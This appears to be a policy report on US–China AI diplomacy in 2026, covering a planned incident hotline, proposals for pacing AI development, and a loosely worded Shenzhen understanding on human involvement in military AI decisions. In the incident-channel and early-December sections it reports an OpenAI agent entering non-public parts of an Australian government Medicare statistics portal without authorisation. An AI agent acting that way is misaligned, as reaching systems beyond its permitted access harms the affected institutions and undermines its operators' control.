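### What an incident channel can do

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison fits the channel's purpose reasonably well, which is to stop an accident from looking like an attack.

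In June an OpenAI agent had already gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, officials in Beijing might well have suspected American spies. A working channel would let Washington tell them that the intrusion was an accident, name the company that caused it, and pass on the technical details they needed to shut the agent out. The same would apply if a Chinese agent got into an American bank.

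A channel does not help if a government declines to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries already had a telephone link. With AI, a government may also not know that there is anything to report, because companies own the systems and may take weeks to notice what their agents have done.

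A government that calls to report an accident reveals something about what its most advanced systems can do and admits that it failed to control them. The government that receives the call has to decide whether to believe the report, and the channel provides no way to check it. A state that had carried out a deliberate cyberattack would have reason to blame a runaway program.

Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. The announcement also did not establish who would answer the calls, how soon after an incident a report was due, or whether companies had to inform their own governments. Unlike a phone line that either side may choose to use, a duty to report any loss of control within a day, for example, would place a real obligation on developers in both countries.

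Even in its weakest form, the channel was probably worth setting up, because it took little effort and a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers could do great harm. Washington and Beijing would each want a channel for that reason whichever of them was ahead, so its creation is little evidence for or against US leverage.

### Whether anyone proposed a limit to Xi

No official account of the summit mentions either president asking for a slowdown, a cap on training or tests of the other's models. Trump had spent the previous fortnight ridiculing the idea, so he is unlikely to have raised it with Xi himself. Lower-ranking officials could have explored something narrower in private. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consulting firm, had expected discussion of an agreement not to weaponise AI and of principles for preventing non-state actors from misusing AI models.

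Xi did not publicly ask for a limit either. At his meeting with Trump on 24 September, he said the two countries could continue their dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* describes the Chinese leadership as keen to keep the technology under human control, but the remark it quotes from Xi is about misuse. Two days later, China's vice-president, Han Zheng, told the United Nations that countries should take a "people-centered approach" to AI. These statements were so general that Washington could have agreed with all of them without changing anything. Human control received more attention when the presidents met again in November.

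Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed a serious limit, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous lines of research. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Nothing the governments announced in September was a first step towards such a limit, unless the dialogue later turned into a negotiation.

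Most analysts had expected this. Triolo thought any agreement was "a long way" off because the two countries had not settled basic matters such as which models to test, how to test them and what role governments should play. Chen said Xi saw AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power and did not need American permission to speed up or slow down.

Others saw a chance for an agreement. Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. The blog Continuations compared Xi's visit to Nixon's trip to China and argued that even a rough agreement could considerably delay recursive self-improvement, which depends on adding huge amounts of computing capacity. It also noted that Americans of both parties disliked new data centres. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was doubtful about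 a slowdown but advised readers not to rule the two leaders out.

The optimists were right that an agreement was possible in principle and that Trump could have presented it at home as a triumph. But he had been saying all month that he did not want an agreement, and they gave this too little weight.

### If the leader will not trade its lead

The entente strategy assumed that the leading country would at some point stop and offer a deal, but Trump treated the US lead as a reason not to. If whoever wins in AI wins overall, a president who expects to win has no reason to trade the lead for any Chinese concession.

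Supporters of the strategy could reply that September 2026 was too early for a deal. Aschenbrenner proposed making an offer only once American victory was clear, and McGuire thought an effective agreement was impossible until the lead was much longer. Both positions are consistent with refusing a deal in September 2026, but they depend on a later government being more willing to share the gains when it had almost secured them. Trump did not mention any stage at which he would make an offer.

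A refusal may also convince Beijing that falling behind will not bring a settlement. It would then have to catch up or obstruct the leader while it still can. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. Aschenbrenner had meant his offer partly to prevent this kind of desperate move, so a longer lead without the offer carries that risk.

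In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accepted that China would never agree to a pacing deal that kept it permanently in second place. They argued that the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. Such a threat is closer to leverage, as this report defines it, than anything the administration tried. But it works only if Washington will relent when China agrees, so it needs a government that wants the deal. It also rules out an unconditional ban on chip sales like the one Amodei favoured.

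By the end of November, Amodei himself was concentrating on what could be done without China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for American legislation and listed what Anthropic was already doing. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

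A wait of two or three months is a large part of a four-to-eight-month lead, and it would recur with each new model. The US would lose less of its lead than that, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Still, such a law would use part of the lead for safety, which Amodei had always said was one of its uses, and would require nothing from China in return.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought this was far too little. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and, because the US lead was nowhere near that long, probably an international agreement as well. He advised pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China kept racing anyway, he proposed that American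 companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

Unlike any earlier proposal, Lifland's plan would have the United States give up some of its lead first, to show that it meant to keep a bargain. Aschenbrenner and Amodei had wanted to hold on to the lead until China conceded. An offer from a stronger rival is hard to accept because the rival might break its promises, and an American move first would ease that doubt. It would also provide the first real evidence of what China does when the United States holds back, the point on which Amodei and Tegmark had disagreed since 2024. But the United States would give up a few months of a lead that was only a few months long, and Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay.

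## The Shenzhen meeting and military decisions, November 2026

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. The most specific result on AI was a reported understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions. Bessent described it on television the next day, but neither government put it in writing.

### What Bessent expected of the dialogue

Bessent had set out the American agenda for the new AI dialogue at a dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to set up the incident channel agreed in September.

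The item on testing came closest to the subject of a safety bargain. But a government that shares its testing methods can still test as little as it likes and allow the release of a model that fails. The second agreement on Amodei's September list would have required testing. Exchanging methods could be a step towards that, because two governments that measure a danger in the same way can later agree on a limit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

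China may not have accepted this agenda. Its public summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human control as subjects. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) reported Bessent's speech for Xinhua but mentioned only the aims of guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings. Their article was short and covered several speakers, so the omission may mean little.

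Bessent did not say what China would get for cooperating or lose by refusing. He said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. Washington's specific demands that month were about trade. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that Greer had pressed He Lifeng the week before to keep China's promises on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals.

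### The dialogue and the channel in early December

The two governments had promised another exchange by the end of November but had not announced a date by 17 November. By early December there was no known announcement that it had taken place, and so no list of attendees.

The exchange may have happened quietly. China disclosed the September talks only after they were over, and did not name the participants. The two governments may also have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue, and he travelled there with Trump. But the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

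The channel had a similar status. The two governments had agreed to create it, but on 10 November Bessent still described it as something they were going to establish. A week later, according to EconoTimes, the questions left open in September, such as who would staff it and which incidents to report, still had no public answer. By early December, there was no known report of it working.

The United States and China could disagree about which incidents to report. In the Australian case in June, an OpenAI model entered parts of a Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. An American official might consider such an intrusion too minor to report, but Chinese officials might disagree if it had happened to one of their ministries. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists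 that the two countries lacked shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before Trump and Xi met in September. That suggests officials had already settled the matter, so Trump probably did not win it from Xi at the meeting.

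The two armed forces have a separate group for crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. China's defence ministry said they discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). The account does not mention AI. The group would be a natural place to work out what the presidents' understanding on military decisions meant, but it met more than two weeks before Bessent announced that understanding.

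### Three accounts of the meeting

The Shenzhen meeting was friendly and settled little. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug, but no resolution of the disputes over AI chips and export controls. The new American rule on remote use of chips took effect the same day.

According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not record Trump agreeing to this proposal, and it does not mention military decisions. It does record agreement on a plan of action for the relationship of "strategic stability", so Xinhua was willing to report some agreements.

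Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that day, he also said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The two positions are compatible, since an arrangement between two countries is not a global rule. But it was still unclear in November what Trump meant by "guardrails". He had talked of "standard guardrails" in May, then said in September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong president.

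Bessent gave the third account on CNBC on 20 November. According to AsiaOne, he called the understanding on military decisions one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He had some reason to exaggerate its importance, because the administration had said in advance that the trip would not produce a tariff agreement, and he offered no specific results on trade. But Xi's remark about human control is close enough to Bessent's version that the presidents could well have discussed the subject and Bessent described their conversation as an agreement.

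The statements after the meeting did not include the understanding, whereas in Lima the White House and the Chinese government had both published the sentence on nuclear weapons. Without a written text, neither side knows exactly what the other thinks it promised, and a Chinese general who wanted to automate an operation would have only Xi's broad remark to consider.

### Broader than Lima, and weaker

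| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | Military decisions made with AI, perhaps only major ones |
| What humans must do | Keep control | Be involved |
| Evidence of agreement | Matching accounts from both governments | Bessent's description |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None |
| Means of checking | None | None |

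The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. Most military uses of AI are non-nuclear, such as choosing targets, steering drones and breaking into enemy networks. If both armed forces actually kept humans in charge of all these uses, that would be a larger achievement than the Lima promise.

Its scope depends on which of Bessent's statements one uses. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI. That would include a drone's choice of a single target. He then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which might allow the drone to make that choice. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That wording would allow a human to order the start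 of an invasion and leave the rest to machines.

He did not define "major". An attack on an aircraft carrier would surely qualify, but a cyberattack that cut off power to a port or the sinking of a small unmanned boat might not. If a thousand drones each make a minor decision to fire, those decisions may also add up to a major battle that no human decided to start.

"Involved" is even harder to define. Suppose an AI system proposes 600 targets an hour and one officer has to approve each. The officer has six seconds per target, which is enough to press a button but not to check whether the target is a missile launcher or a bus. A human is involved in every decision, but the AI system is in effect making them. The Lima statement's word, "control", is vague too, but it would be harder to apply to this case.

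The two countries had already used different standards. A Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, required weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not require a person to approve each shot. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China proposed a narrow definition that counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could not be stopped once started. Both governments could therefore accept Bessent's sentence without changing their plans, and each could later accuse the other of breaking it.

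Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (28 November 2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### Why neither side could check

A missile looks the same from the outside whether an officer or a program launched it, so inspectors would need access to secret military software, as with the Lima statement. Neither country is likely to allow that, because the same access would show an enemy how to deceive the system. Even an honest inspection could be out of date the next day, because many weapons can switch between waiting for approval and acting alone. Records made after an attack might show who had approved it, but the attacking country would hold them.

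A promise that nobody can check may still hold if each side would keep it anyway. Suppose that letting AI act alone gives a country's armed forces 5 units of benefit from greater speed, but does 8 units of harm by raising the risk of starting a war by accident. The country will keep humans involved whatever the other side does. Once a war has begun, an accident can no longer start it, so the harm might fall to 3. The benefit might rise to 20, because the enemy is jamming the radio links between commanders and their drones. Both sides would then want to automate, even if each believed the other was keeping its promise.

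On these invented numbers, the promise holds in peacetime but fails in war, when most of the decisions it covers would be made. The Lima statement is more likely to hold in war. A mistaken nuclear launch would still be a catastrophe during a conventional war, so both governments would still have a strong reason to keep humans in control of the decision to launch.

The promise could still be useful before a war. In a crisis at sea, for example, a human who has to approve the first shot might notice that a radar reading is wrong. The two armed forces could strengthen the promise at little risk by telling each other which kinds of action need an officer's approval and how senior the officer must be. Neither could verify what the other said, but getting caught in a false statement would be more embarrassing if the statement were precise.

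### Whether the lead produced it

In the same interview, Bessent said an agreement that humans must be involved in launching major operations had "nothing to do with competition". Taken literally, this means the American lead was not the cause of the agreement. That would be a considerable change from May, when he said the United States could discuss AI with China because it was ahead.

He may have meant only to give an assurance that competition would not affect the agreement, which is how AsiaOne's report presents the remark. That concerns whether the agreement will last rather than how it came about, so the remark is weak evidence that the lead gave the US no bargaining power. What each side gave up is better evidence.

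By that measure, the lead probably did little. Both governments publicly supported human control before they met. At the White House on 24 September, Xi had called for AI to stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and Bessent had put human judgment on the American agenda nine days before Shenzhen. Washington therefore had no known Chinese refusal to overcome, and there is no sign that it offered chips, access to models or anything else in exchange. It had just tightened the chip rules, which gave Xi an obvious reason to withhold his agreement if he thought it was a valuable concession.

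A supporter of the entente strategy could answer that the lead had already influenced China. In September 2024 China refused to sign the Seoul document on military AI, and two months later it accepted a sentence about nuclear weapons only. By November 2026 it had apparently accepted human involvement in major military operations of every kind. Over that period, American models had become much better at hacking, and officials in Beijing had begun to see them as potential weapons. The side with weaker AI has more to fear from a war fought at machine speed, so it has more reason to want humans involved in decisions. On this reading, China changed its position without an explicit threat because it could see what the American systems might do, and Xi's public support for human control is a result of the lead.

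This is a plausible account of why Xi raised the subject, but it fits less well with the idea that the United States gained a concession. If China wanted human control because it was behind, the understanding would restrain the United States more, since the country with the better AI gives up more by making its systems wait for a person. The United States would then have accepted a limit that China wanted, in return for the same promise from China, which it could not check. Both countries might still benefit, because an accidental war would be less likely, but the United States would not have used its lead to set the terms.

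The negotiating record could show which side proposed the military wording and whether the other resisted. If American officials had asked for it for months and China agreed only after seeing what Mythos could do, the case that the US lead gave it bargaining power would be much stronger. Chinese officials have not publicly confirmed Bessent's version, so they may not think they agreed to the wording.

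Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That is a reason to keep the lead whatever China agrees to. The US could still make promises that don't restrict the laboratories, such as keeping an officer involved in a missile launch, but a limit on training or release would slow them down. A government that sees the lead as its main protection would want a great deal in return for such a limit, and Bessent did not say what the US would want.
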